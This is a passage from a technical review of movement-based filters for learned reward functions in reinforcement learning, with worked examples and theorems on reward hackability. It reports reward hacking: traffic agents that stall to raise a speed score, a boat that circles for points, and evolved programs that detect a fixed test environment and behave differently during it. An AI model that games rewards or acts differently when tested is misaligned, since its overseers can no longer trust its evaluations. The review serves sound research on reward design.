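Three reference policies help the designer choose a threshold: one that does nothing, one that does the task competently and one that acts at random. The do-nothing policy gives the lower limit, which can be above zero. If noise shifts a robot's measured position by 1 centimetre at every step, a motionless robot appears to travel 10 metres in 1,000 steps. The competent policy shows how much movement the task needs.

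If m₀ is the average measure for doing nothing and m_c the average for the competent policy, the designer can set the threshold at

τ = m₀ + α (m_c − m₀),

where α is a fraction between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, an agent must move at least half as much as the competent policy, after subtracting any apparent movement of a motionless agent.

Comparison with the random policy shows whether this threshold distinguishes competent movement from random movement. On an empty eight-by-eight board, a competent cart takes 14 moves to get from one corner to the opposite one. A cart that starts in the same corner and picks directions at random for 48 steps sometimes bumps into the edge, but still travels about 40 cells on average. No path-length threshold could therefore exclude the random cart without also excluding the competent one. Net displacement is more useful here because the random cart finishes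 only about 6 cells from its start on average, while the competent cart finishes 14 away. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 7, just above the random average, so some random runs will still pass.

Suppose the designer tests two reward models on this board. One gives 0.05 for every step in contact with a wall, and the other gives 1 for entering the exit. Carts trained on the first stay in their starting corner, so net displacement is 0 for all five seeds and the filter rejects the model. With the second, the cart reaches the exit in four seeds and stalls in one. The filter keeps this model, and the designer can treat the stalled run as a training failure.

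The competent policy must run on the same task and from the same starting positions as the agent under test. Some tasks involve a lot of standing still. Starting positions matter because a cart that starts next to the exit needs only one move, and a threshold based on longer journeys would count that as a stall.

### Simulated traffic that stalled to raise a speed score

Several recent systems measure movement for purposes other than discarding learned reward functions. One of them, described in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026), shows particularly clearly why a reward score needs a movement measure beside it. The system generates simulated traffic for testing self-driving cars. Its model learns to imitate recorded road users, and an operator can then steer the simulated ones towards a better score for safety, keeping to the road, speed or acceleration.

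Each score is a hand-written sum of penalties. The speed score penalises forward speed and turning speed, so a vehicle scores higher the less it moves and highest when it is stationary, even though an engineer who steers towards this score presumably wants calmer driving.

Lu and colleagues measured how far steering raised the speed score compared with unsteered traffic generated from the same random noise. They also recorded two checks on the vehicles' actual movement. The first was a stall fraction, here the share of road users that moved less than 0.1 metres per step. With ten steps per second, this means slower than 1 metre per second. The second was the average speed as a percentage of the speed in the recorded traffic. The table gives the results for three versions of the model, all steered towards the speed score:

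| Version | Training steps | Rise in speed score | Stalled road users | Speed relative to recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, hard gates | 40,000 | 51.3 | 75.9% | 61% |
| Later, hard gates | 200,000 | 9.5 | 65.4% | 94% |
| Final, soft gates | 200,000 | 8.15 | 65.1% | 94.7% |

The early version responded about six times as strongly as the final one when judged by the speed score alone. The movement checks show that it did so largely by suppressing motion, which Lu and colleagues describe as reward hacking.

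The stall fraction is hard to interpret without a reference. A filter that rejected any version with a stall fraction above 50 per cent would reject all three. For the final version, about 63 per cent of road users stalled without steering, and steering added only 2.1 percentage points. Many of the road users that stalled without steering were presumably parked or waiting in traffic. Comparing speeds with the recordings separates the versions much more clearly because the recordings serve as the competent reference policy.

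The "gates" in the table are not movement gates. They determine which road users receive safety and map labels during training. Under the hard gates, a road user received a safety label only if it came within 5 metres of another or within 6 seconds of a collision. The soft gates label everyone but multiply the risk at each step by

exp(−c/2) × exp(−t/3),

where c is the clearance in metres and t the time to collision in seconds. A pair 1 metre apart and 1 second from a collision gets a weight of about 0.43, while a pair at the old limits of 5 metres and 6 seconds gets about 0.01.

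Lu and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that stalling is one of two failures that soft gates address. After 200,000 training steps, the versions with hard and soft gates stalled almost equally often and drove at almost the same speed. The improvement over the early version must therefore have come mainly from something other than soft gates. The later hard-gate version had five times as much training, received more map information and used training examples that began at random points in the recordings, but the experiment does not separate the effects of these changes.

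Soft gates may have helped with safety. Steering towards the safety score raised it by 0.66 in the final version, which uses soft gates. With hard gates it rose by 0.21, but the standard deviation was 0.22, so this is hard to distinguish from no change. The sizes of the increases are not directly comparable because the two versions apply safety labels to different groups of road users. The movement checks suggest that the traffic was not safer simply because it was slower. Steering for safety added only 0.9 percentage points to the stall fraction and left the average speed at 97.9 per cent of the recorded speed.

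Some trade-off between the speed score and movement remained. With steering five times as strong, the final version's speed score rose by 14.1, but the increase in stalling grew from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points and relative speed dropped to 89.1 per cent. A designer using these checks as a filter would have to decide how much lost speed to tolerate.

### Penalties for standing still

A filter measures movement after training. Some designers instead penalise a lack of movement in the reward, which changes what the agent learns. The inspection robot in *Sight Over Site*, which often rotated in place until time ran out, has such a penalty in its hand-written reward.

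The robot earns up to 0.2 per step for facing the target and loses 0.05 for each step that passes, so it can gain up to 0.15 per step by standing still and facing the target. The added penalty subtracts 0.5 for any step on which the robot is within about 9 centimetres of each of its last three positions, a distance equal to a quarter of the farthest it can move in one step. With the penalty, the robot loses at least 0.35 per step by standing still.

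The published numbers help explain why the robot got stuck. Without discounting, a robot that faces the target for the full 100 steps collects about 15, then loses 10 for running out of time, for a total of about 5. A typical success earns about 15, of which 10 is for seeing the target and most of the rest is for approaching a good viewpoint. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 10. Standing still is therefore better for a robot that succeeds in less than about 60 per cent of its attempts.

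The penalty lowers the total for standing still to below −40. Even driving into an obstacle then scores higher, so the penalty could teach the robot to crash on purpose, as the car in the driving simulation learned to leave the road. This did not happen on a large scale. In tests that allowed no collisions, the trained robot saw its target in 81 per cent of episodes. The researchers report no run without the penalty, so the size of its effect is unknown.

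Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Robot Obstacle Avoidance and Generalization Methods*, use a stricter rule for a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target among obstacles. The robot earns rewards for facing the target and getting closer to it, which the researchers noticed can lead it to take tiny actions and stop moving. Their rule counts a step as invalid if the robot has hardly changed position and its action is also very small. After a set number of invalid steps in a row, the robot receives a penalty and the episode ends. The count resets whenever either condition fails, so the robot isn't penalized for an occasional pause.

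Because of the second condition, the rule misses some robots that stay in place. A robot spinning on the spot chooses a large turning speed, and one wedged against a wall may keep choosing a large forward speed, so neither counts as invalid. The inspection robot's rule uses only the position and would penalise both. A designer who wants to catch self-blocking should therefore measure the robot's change in position rather than the speeds it chooses.

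Ending the episode saves training time when the robot is standing still, but the robot may learn to stand still to end the episode unless the penalty is larger than the losses it would avoid by ending early. Wang and colleagues tested the other two parts of their method separately but did not compare robots with and without this mechanism, so its contribution is unknown.

### Choosing rewards by task performance

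Designers who can measure success directly have a better test than movement. They can train an agent on each candidate reward function and keep the candidate whose agent performs best. Li and colleagues write the search as

R* = argmax F(π_R),

where π_R is the policy trained on reward function R and F is a task measure such as the success rate. "Argmax" means the reward function that gives the highest value of F.

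In their system, a language model writes candidate reward functions as code. The system trains a policy on each one, measures the policy's performance and passes the results back to the language model, which writes the next batch. Each search tests 72 candidates for walking robots and 128 for the other tasks, then returns the highest-scoring candidate.

Earlier systems differ mainly in which candidates they build on. Eureka keeps only the best candidate from each batch and tries to improve it. REvolve maintains a population and chooses parents according to their scores. RF-Agent arranges past candidates in a tree and balances promising branches against those it has tried less often. In all of them, a reward function that produces a motionless agent is kept only if that agent scores competitively on the task measure.

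Whether immobility is excluded therefore depends on the choice of measure. In the tasks with two robot hands, F is the success rate, so hands that never move score zero. For walking robots, F counts falls and errors in following a commanded velocity, so a motionless robot may avoid falls but still makes an error whenever it is commanded to move.

A designer who has F may still need to search for a reward, because an agent trained directly on F can fail to learn. Li and colleagues tried this on ten two-handed tasks by rewarding the agent only for success. The average success rate was 1.4 per cent, compared with 91.8 per cent for the rewards their search found. Success was too rare to learn from, but the researchers could still use it to judge a finished policy. A filter uses a movement measure in a similar way. Movement alone would be a poor reward, since the agent might just run in circles,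 but measuring it can still show whether a finished policy leaves the agent standing still.

The test has limits. F. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can score well through unnatural movements that their text-based records do not reveal. When no task measure is available, which is often the reason for learning a reward, movement can serve as a weak substitute.

Cardenoso and Caarls tried to do without a task measure written by people. In their system, language models read a description of the task, write several measures and vote on the best one. The researchers checked the results with conventional measures. For two simulated bodies that had to run forward, one four-legged and one human-shaped, they used average forward velocity. Over an uninterrupted run, this equals the net forward displacement divided by the time taken, so it is close to zero for a body that stands still, shuttles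 back and forth or runs in circles.

The whole search was run ten times for each of five tasks. On average, the resulting reward functions did worse than the simulator's default reward in every task. The best of the ten, tested with new seeds, beat the default in at least three tasks. Eureka, which used the conventional measures during its search, also did worse than the default on average. Most reward functions produced this way therefore need screening, even after a search has selected them.

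### Movement requirements in evaluation

Evolutionary search has long used an all-or-nothing version of such screening, called a minimal criterion. A candidate that fails the criterion leaves no offspring, however well it does otherwise, and the search compares the remaining candidates by a separate standard. In 2010, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley combined a minimal criterion with a search for novel behaviour. A criterion that required a minimum distance travelled would resemble a movement filter, but it would screen individual behaviours rather than the reward functions that produced them.

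Tests of self-driving software need a similar rule because a parked car causes few collisions. The nuPlan benchmark compares a car's progress with that of a recorded human driver, and gives the car a score of zero for a scenario if it makes too little progress. This rule works like a filter on driving behaviour, whatever reward the software learned from. NAVSIM, another driving benchmark, includes progress in a weighted average instead of filtering, so a parked car loses points but can keep those it earns for safety and comfort.

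*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses a speed threshold to evaluate walking styles. In one task, a simulated four-legged body has to creep forward like a spider, and in another it has to crawl sideways like a crab. The score measures whether the right pairs of feet touch the ground together, but only at moments when the body is moving faster than 0.1 metres per second. The threshold applies to forward speed for the spider and to sideways speed in either direction for the crab.

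The threshold prevents a stationary body from gaining credit for well-placed feet. However, scoring only the moments when the body is moving is weaker than requiring it to move throughout. If the score is an average over those moments, a body that takes a few good steps and then stops could still do well. A crab that shuttles left and right would also meet the speed requirement.

For two walking styles of a robot dog, Sadikoglu and colleagues multiply scores for staying upright, matching a commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly. A zero on any score makes the total zero, so a robot cannot make up for standing still by being stable and smooth.

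LAPP, one of the systems Sadikoglu and colleagues tested, comes close to a case in which this kind of measure is used to evaluate a learned reward. LAPP trains a reward model on a language model's preferences between stretches of behaviour, and they removed its usual hand-written reward, leaving only the learned one. On the trotting task, the robot scored 0 per cent on the combined measure, yet a panel of video-analysing language models rated its movement 3.94 out of 5 on average. It is unclear from the combined score which of the four parts failed, so the robot may have stood still, or moved at the wrong speed or with the wrong steps.

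## What does a movement filter miss, and what does it wrongly reject?

A filter that measures only movement can pass a bad reward function because the agent moves enough (a false accept) or throw out a good one because the agent moves too little (a false reject). False accepts take more forms, because an agent can move a lot without doing anything useful.

### Loops that cover distance

The racing boat mentioned earlier is the best-known case. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners using the game's own score. The score rises when a boat hits targets along the route, not when it advances around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it circled repeatedly, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent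 more than human players without finishing the race.

This boat would pass a test of path length or stall fraction. It could also pass the two measures that sorted all five behaviours correctly in the 48-step table. Those measures worked there because the unwanted loops were small and began at the starting position. If the lagoon is 400 metres from the start and the filter requires the boat to get at least 300 metres away, the boat passes before its first circle. A large circle can also cover as many distinct cells as a stretch of the course.

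Some loops are harder to describe in advance. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures by selection, includes one about an agent that played the Atari game Q*bert. The agent completed the first level in a sequence that triggered an unknown bug. The game did not advance, the platforms blinked, and the agent moved around seemingly aimlessly while its score climbed to nearly a million, compared with a previous record of about 24,000.

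Designers can forbid particular loops. *PRIMAL* (2018), a method for guiding many agents across a shared grid, prevents an agent during training from returning to the cell it occupied one step earlier. The agent can't alternate between two cells, but it can still circle a block of four. For the boat, a better measure would be progress along the course. But to define progress, the designer has to know the intended route, which is part of what the intended reward would express. Fitting a measure more closely to the task therefore makes the filter depend more on knowledge of that task.

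### The wrong direction and the wrong manner

A filter that measures distance but ignores direction can pass an agent that moves backwards. *Panini* (2026), a study of automatic robot design, sampled 100 eight-limbed bodies and drove them all with the same fixed rhythm for two simulated seconds. Their displacement ranged from −0.34 to +0.88 metres and averaged 0.13. A filter that required 0.3 metres in any direction would pass the body that moved 0.34 metres backwards and reject one that moved 0.2 metres forwards.

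Measuring displacement along the desired direction solves this problem. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025) scores simulated vehicles this way. For machines that throw a boulder, it multiplies the boulder's greatest height by its greatest distance along the target direction, and requires a height of more than 3 metres. Multiplying the two discourages machines that do well on only one measure. A throw 10 metres up and 1 metre forward scores 10, while one 5 metres up and 5 metres forward scores 25.

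An agent can also travel the right distance in the right direction and still do the task badly. Sadikoglu and colleagues give the example of a robot dog that should trot but pulls itself along with its front legs and drags its hind legs. Measuring directed displacement would not reveal this problem. Measuring the stall fraction would not reveal the failure of the reaching arm that folded up and spun very fast, because the arm never stopped moving.

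### Movement by accident

In 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He selected them for average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would move with limbs or like snakes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts that the creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further.

When a rigid pole topples around its foot, its centre moves sideways by half its height and its tip by the full height. A filter that required the centre to move 1 metre would therefore pass any falling pole taller than 2 metres. Sims addressed this by letting each creature settle before he began to measure.

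Li, Matthews and Kriegman (2023) took the same precaution in *Reinforcement learning for freeform robot design*. Their program builds robots from small cubes on a grid 20 cubes high, and its reward is the largest horizontal distance between any cube's first and last positions. A tower of full height could earn about 20 cube lengths by falling over once. They warn that such a reward can favour ever taller robots that move by falling, so they let each robot settle for five simulated seconds and measured its movement over the next five. They present this risk as a reason for the settling period, not as a measured result.

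A settling period removes only falls that happen immediately. A robot that controls its own balance could stand until measurement starts and then topple. Changing the measure can also open a new loophole, as Krcah found when he bred creatures to jump. He first scored the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures became tall towers that did not move. He then scored how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground, which produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung their feet into the air, scoring almost ten times as high as before without jumping.

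In these cases, the search optimised the movement measure, which is far more likely to exploit its flaws than a single check after training. The search could also change the robots' bodies, while a designer testing reward functions usually keeps the body the same. But even a robot whose body doesn't change can slide down a slope or drift in a current. Running the do-nothing policy, which the previous section suggested for setting a threshold, shows how much the robot moves without effort.

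### Good behaviour that looks like stalling

Some tasks, like those of the goalkeeper and the legged robot described earlier, call for little movement. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* also rewarded its keeper continuously for playing near the middle line. *PRIMAL* lets agents stay still for several steps in a row, though not step straight back, and on a crowded grid an agent may have to wait for another to pass.

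Basing the threshold on how far a competent policy moves prevents some of these false rejects. If a good keeper covers 30 metres in a test, a designer might require 15 metres instead of an arbitrary 200. But the threshold must also be higher than the distance covered by an agent that does nothing. When a robot's task is to guard a doorway, a good guard moves almost as little as a broken one, so no minimum distance separates them. The designer would need a different test, such as whether the robot blocks an intruder.

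A filter can also reject a reward function that is nearly right. Sadikoglu and colleagues instruct the language model that proposes new rewards to distinguish coordinated leg movement without travel from inactivity. They treat wide, rhythmic leg swings as a valuable partial success, even when forward speed is close to zero. Such a robot may need only one more change to its reward before it walks. A filter based on net displacement would reject it along with a robot that lies on the floor.

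Their system stores failed attempts for later use. Without access to any past experiments, its average accuracy on three walking tasks fell from 51 to 11 per cent. That comparison also removed the records of successes, so it does not show how much the failures contributed. The reported spread covers repeated tests of one selected policy, not repeated searches, so part of the gap may be luck.

### Where, how and how often the agent runs

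A filter judges a reward function from a small sample of behaviour. Suppose a trained cart freezes in 10 per cent of possible board layouts. If the designer tests it on five random layouts, it has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of moving in all of them. The designer would need 29 layouts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one freeze. Even when a freeze appears in the sample, averaging can hide it. A cart that travels 14 cells in nine layouts and none in the tenth averages 12.6, which is above a threshold of 7. A designer who cares about rare freezes therefore has to check the share of runs that stall as well as the average.

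Results close to the threshold are unreliable even when the layouts are representative. Suppose the threshold is again 7 cells, and a good reward function produces carts that travel 7.5 cells on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between seeds. If the distances are normally distributed, about 40 per cent of seeds fall below the threshold. A filter that rejects a candidate when most of its seeds fail would reject this one about 32 per cent of the time with five seeds, and still 16 per cent of the time with 25. With the same standard deviation, a bad reward function that averages 6.5 cells would be accepted as often as the good one is rejected. Publishing the measured distances alongside the filter's decisions would show readers which decisions were close.

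The training rules matter too. In *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026) trained controllers for 100 simulated robot bodies with the same hand-written reward, forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. They varied only the rule that ends a training episode after a fall. One rule ended it when the torso dropped below 20 per cent of its starting height, another used 50 per cent, and the third never ended it for a fall. They trained three seeds for each body and rule, for a total of 900 runs.

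In one example, a body walked under the 20 per cent rule but made no forward progress when falls never ended an episode. Under the 50 per cent rule, its episode ended at the ninth step. A movement filter would pass the reward function in the first case and reject it in the other two, although the reward was the same. Qiu and colleagues ranked bodies, not reward functions, but the choice of rule had a large overall effect on the rankings. The correlation between rankings under the 50 per cent rule and rankings without fall resets was only 0.21, compared with an expected 0.89 if they differed only by chance between seeds.

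Their study also shows that a single threshold can fail in two ways. The centre of a torso lying on the floor is still 0.1 metres high. For the 28 shortest bodies, 20 per cent of the starting height was less than that, so the 20 per cent rule could never detect a torso on the floor. The 50 per cent rule stopped episodes too early for 11 bodies, within 20 steps on average. Each body starts slightly above the ground, and the rule could stop the episode as the body dropped. A minimum distance that suits one robot or board may fail in the same two ways on another, so the designer should check it on each one.

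### What a filter does to 100 candidates

The value of a movement filter depends on which failures are common. In an invented example, 50 of 100 candidate reward functions are good, 20 make the agent immobile, and 30 make it move but do the wrong thing. The filter rejects 19 of the 20 that cause immobility and 4 of the 50 good ones, but passes all 30 that produce the wrong movement. This leaves 77 candidates, of which 46 are good, so the share of good candidates rises from 50 to about 60 per cent.

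Making the filter more accurate would add little. A perfect movement filter would leave 50 good candidates out of 80, or 62.5 per cent. The busy failures set this limit, and the filter cannot detect them. In general, with g good candidates, m immobile ones and b busy ones, the share of good candidates after filtering is

g(1 − f) / [g(1 − f) + m(1 − c) + b],

where f is the share of good candidates that the filter wrongly rejects and c is the share of immobile ones that it catches. In the example, f is 8 per cent and c is 95 per cent. If these rates stay the same and only the mix of failures changes, the result is very different:

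| Good | Immobile | Busy but wrong | Good share before | Good share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 50% | 86% |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 50% | 60% |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 48% |

In the last row, the filter does harm. It has no immobile candidates to catch, so it only discards good ones.

There is still a good case for using a filter. It adds little work, because the designer can read the agent's positions from test runs that are worth doing anyway. Training takes much more effort, but a designer who wants to inspect or compare agents has to train them with or without a filter. The designer also doesn't need to know the intended reward.

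The failure a movement filter catches has also appeared in very different settings, including the frozen Atari reward models, the imitation learners with an always-positive reward, and three of the four ship controllers. These experiments do not show how often learned rewards in general cause it, so designers have to estimate the mix of failures for their own task, for example by watching a sample of agents before deciding whether to filter.

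A false reject is also easy to reverse if the designer sets rejected candidates aside instead of deleting them. In the example, checking the 23 motionless or slow agents takes less time than checking all 100. If the designer then restores the four good ones, 81 candidates remain, of which 50 are good.

### Searching against the same filter

The filter in the example catches 95 per cent of immobile candidates, but only among candidates not already selected with it. Suppose the one it missed makes the cart creep along a wall for 7 cells, the minimum distance, and then park. If the designer generates 20 variants of this reward function and half keep the creep, the filter rejects only 10 of the 20 variants, compared with 19 of the original 20 candidates. Each further round of copying and filtering favours candidates that pass only because they creep the minimum distance.

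The effect is stronger if the search also penalizes something that movement increases, such as energy use. Among otherwise equal candidates, the search then selects the one whose agent moves just far enough to pass the filter.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment in which a researcher named Ofria tried to stop mutations from making self-copying programs copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's fixed inputs and to copy quickly everywhere else.

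Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but programs then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed in the normal environment, along each line of descent. The equivalent for a movement filter would be to measure movement during actual use, as well as in a fixed test that has been used many times during the search.

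Some systems that design rewards already combine filters with repeated selection. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025) describes one for coordinating groups of vehicles that travel together. A language model writes reward functions, and the system trains agents on all of them. It first keeps the runs whose training curves converge well, then uses the one with the best evaluation score as the template for the next round. The filter is meant to keep a reward function that trained badly from becoming a template. But an agent that has learned to stand still can have a very smooth training curve, so only the evaluation score could exclude immobility.

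### Rejections that never reach the reader

A filter can also distort the reported success rate of a method for learning rewards. In the example with 100 candidates, a paper that described only the 77 survivors could claim a success rate of 60 per cent, because 46 of them were good. Someone who used the method and the filter would get a good, accepted reward function from only 46 per cent of attempts. Readers can't calculate this second figure from the first unless the paper also reports the rejection rate.

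The distortion can even reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose two methods each produce 100 reward functions. The filter rejects 90 of the first method's, and 8 of the remaining 10 work. All 100 of the second method's pass, and 60 work. The first method has the higher success rate among reward functions that pass the filter, 80 per cent against 60, but the second produced more than seven times as many working reward functions for the same amount of training.

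Researchers should therefore publish how many candidates they tried and how many they rejected, along with the measure and threshold they used. Some already report such figures for other kinds of screening. *Panini* reports that 6.8 per cent of 500 random robot designs passed its geometry check, which the researchers had set to pass about 7 per cent. Sadikoglu and colleagues count failed attempts towards the search budget.

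Qiu and colleagues released the records of all 900 runs and kept the 11 bodies with misfiring thresholds in their main results. When they repeated the analysis without those bodies, the correlation between rankings rose from 0.21 to 0.25, so excluding them would not have changed the conclusion.

### Why no threshold makes a learned reward safe

A theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows that, in most cases, no filter is strict enough to leave only policies on which the learned reward can be trusted. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

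When all randomised policies are allowed, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two are equivalent, meaning they rank every policy identically, or if one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. A smaller set of policies may allow other unhackable pairs.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cleaning robot. Cleaning the attic, the bedroom or the kitchen is worth 1, but the proxy gives credit only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or does not, this proxy is unhackable, because it never scores a set of rooms higher than one that is worth more.

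The result changes if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too has a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 1.5. The two functions rank these robots in opposite orders, so the same proxy is now hackable.

The general proof uses visit counts. Let F(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The value of the policy is then

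J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where the sum covers all states and actions. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. It ranks policies by how far they lie in that direction. If the points fill even a tiny region, two reward functions that point in genuinely different directions will always rank some pair of points in opposite orders.

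The theorem therefore covers any set that contains a policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities, a region called an open set. On such a set, two unhackable reward functions must be equivalent unless one is trivial. Examples include the set of all randomised policies, the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best value, and the set of policies that nearly always choose the same action in each state.

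It also applies to the policies that pass a movement filter. Suppose the filter requires an average displacement of more than 7 cells and a policy achieves 10. A small enough change to its action probabilities keeps the average above 7, so all nearby policies pass too, and the passing policies include an open set. Raising the threshold removes more policies, but as long as any policy passes, the learned reward stays hackable unless it ranks the passing policies exactly as the intended reward does, or one of the two rewards is trivial.

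For a finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues claimed that every reward function has at least one unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this theorem, which holds only if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. With just two policies, for example, a second reward function can only rank them the same way as the first, reverse the ranking, or rate them equally, which makes it trivial. With three policies whose visit counts form a triangle, a proxy can keep the best one on top and rate the other two equally.

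The theorem states that a suitable proxy exists, but not that fitting a reward model to human data will find it. Checking the fitted model would require the intended reward. A filter can still help by reducing the number of policies to rank. If a designer uses one learned reward to rank 100 trained policies, it could put any of 4,950 pairs in the wrong order. Removing 23 policies leaves 2,926 pairs. But the learned reward could still misorder a pair in which one agent does the task and the other is busy with something else.

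*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar impossibility result for simulators. In any set of policies that contains an open set, the simulator's ranking and the real-world ranking disagree on some pair, unless the two rankings are identical or one of them gives every policy the same value. For finite sets of policies, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy do not guarantee a simulator free of such disagreements. A designer who trains and filters agents in simulation can therefore get wrong rankings from the simulator as well as from the learned reward.

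The definition of hackability is very strict and does not measure how much harm a disagreement does, so a tiny difference between two policies that no agent would ever learn is enough to make a pair of reward functions hackable. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking, and suggest that later definitions could ignore differences below some set size. By that standard, a filter that removes a parked cart can eliminate a serious error even though many small ones remain. Skalse and colleagues also advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment.

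## What repairs a reward model that a filter can only reject?

A movement filter removes candidates but does not improve the reward model. Each rejection is still useful evidence, because it shows the designer an agent collecting learned reward without moving. Some repairs change the reward formula by using neutral rewards, the rotational term or penalties for immobility. Others add information from people, an older reward function or a rule about which states score too highly.

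### Feedback on what the agent does now

The most direct repair is to have people compare clips of the parked agent with clips of a moving one. Suppose the reward model gives 0.05 per step for being in a cell beside a wall. A 25-step clip of a cart parked there then has a total reward of 1.25. If a clip of a moving cart totals 0, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the parked cart a 78 per cent chance of being preferred. When a person picks the moving cart instead, refitting the model to that answer lowers the reward for cells beside the wall.

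In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested training without such updates by collecting all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of events. The researchers explain that an agent's behaviour changes as it trains, so a model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. Beginners at Pong often miss the ball and seldom score, so the model probably learned from the early clips that missing is bad but learned little about winning points.

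A program made the comparisons in that test, and the results cover only three runs. The frozen Atari reward models from 2018 support the same conclusion. More recent methods tend to build in regular feedback without testing the alternative. For example, *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 new comparisons every 5,000 training steps in its simulated robot-arm tasks.

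Human comparisons cost little in 2017. Contractors took three to five seconds for each one, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Judging a robot whose behaviour takes minutes to watch would take far more human time.

Fresh feedback can't correct the reward model if the cart has already stopped moving and every new clip shows it in the same cell. A person will call any two of these clips equal, and the model already predicts a 50 per cent chance that either one is preferred. The designer has to pair clips of the parked cart with clips of a moving one, perhaps from earlier in training. People can also miss a small loop in clips of one or two seconds, because a moment from an endless rally looks like good play.

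### Questions about behaviour nobody has tried

A designer can also look for the reward model's mistakes before any agent exploits them. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method for this called ReQueST, which works as follows:

1. Train a model of the environment on recorded behaviour, so that it can estimate how likely any stretch of behaviour τ is.
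2. Search for the τ with the highest value of J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J measures how useful a question about τ would be and p(τ) is its estimated probability.
3. Ask a person to label each step of τ as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Refit the reward model to all the labels, and return to step 2 until the person is satisfied with its outputs.
5. Use a planner to choose the agent's actions with the finished reward model.

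A high λ keeps the imagined behaviour realistic. Each round uses four versions of J. One is the total predicted reward, used to find behaviour the model may overrate. The other three favour low predicted reward, disagreement among several copies of the reward model, and behaviour unlike anything labelled so far.

In the main test, an agent moved through a square towards a goal region. The initial demonstrations ran from the lower left corner to the goal, and the first reward model wrongly predicted that continuing up and to the right, past the goal, would also be rewarded. The first questions chosen for high predicted reward therefore fell in the upper right corner. After a simulated user labelled them neutral, later questions chosen the same way clustered inside the goal.

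Reddy and colleagues measured the false positive rate, the share of neutral or unsafe states that the reward model classified as good. These errors became rare with ReQueST but persisted with two methods that collected feedback only on real behaviour in the training environment. The final agents started in the upper right corner, near a trap. ReQueST's agent never entered the trap, but agents from the other methods failed in 75 per cent of runs because they had seldom visited that area in training.

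That difference came from the change of starting position. When the agents started in the same place as in training, ReQueST did no better than asking about real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. The questions about high predicted reward cannot fully explain the difference either, because only leaving out the questions about disagreement reduced the reward model's accuracy in this task.

In a second test, on a car-racing game, the questions chosen for novelty showed the car standing still, since most recordings showed it moving. A designer could therefore learn how people rate a parked car before any agent parks. The simulated user labelled a step good only if the car reached a new patch of road, so standing still counted as neutral. Reddy and colleagues do not report a reward model that had overrated standing still.

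A question has to cover enough steps to expose parking. Suppose entering the exit scores 1, the wall cell scores 0.05 per step, and the exit is six moves away. A one-step question, the length used in the square, would show the cart entering the exit. A 50-step question would show it idling for 44 steps and then leaving, because that earns the most total reward.

The method also requires a good model of the environment, which is hard to learn from images. In the racing game, the search produced incomprehensible clips until the researchers restricted it to behaviour that was feasible under their model. All the labels came from simulated users, so the tests did not measure how well people answer such questions.

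### A correction added to an older reward

Designers often have a rough reward function to start from. Cao and colleagues keep it fixed as a prior, r⁰, and learn only a correction, or residual, r′:

r̂(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a)).

The residual takes the prior's score as an input, and the sum of the two has to predict people's choices between clips. The prior can be a hand-written formula, code from a language model or a reward inferred from demonstrations.

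Cao and colleagues tested all three on eight simulated tasks, with ten runs each. Every version did better than PEBBLE, a standard preference-based method without a prior. On a button-pressing task, success was 20 per cent when an imitation reward was retrained on preferences, and 100 per cent when that reward was kept fixed and a residual was added. A program that knew the true reward supplied the preferences in these comparisons.

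In the tasks that used camera images, the hand-written prior only penalised the robot for moving its hand outside a permitted region, so under that prior alone, keeping the hand still inside the region scored as well as any other behaviour. The combined reward still beat PEBBLE, so the residual must have supplied the incentive to move. This is indirect evidence that a residual can repair immobility, though Cao and colleagues did not measure it.

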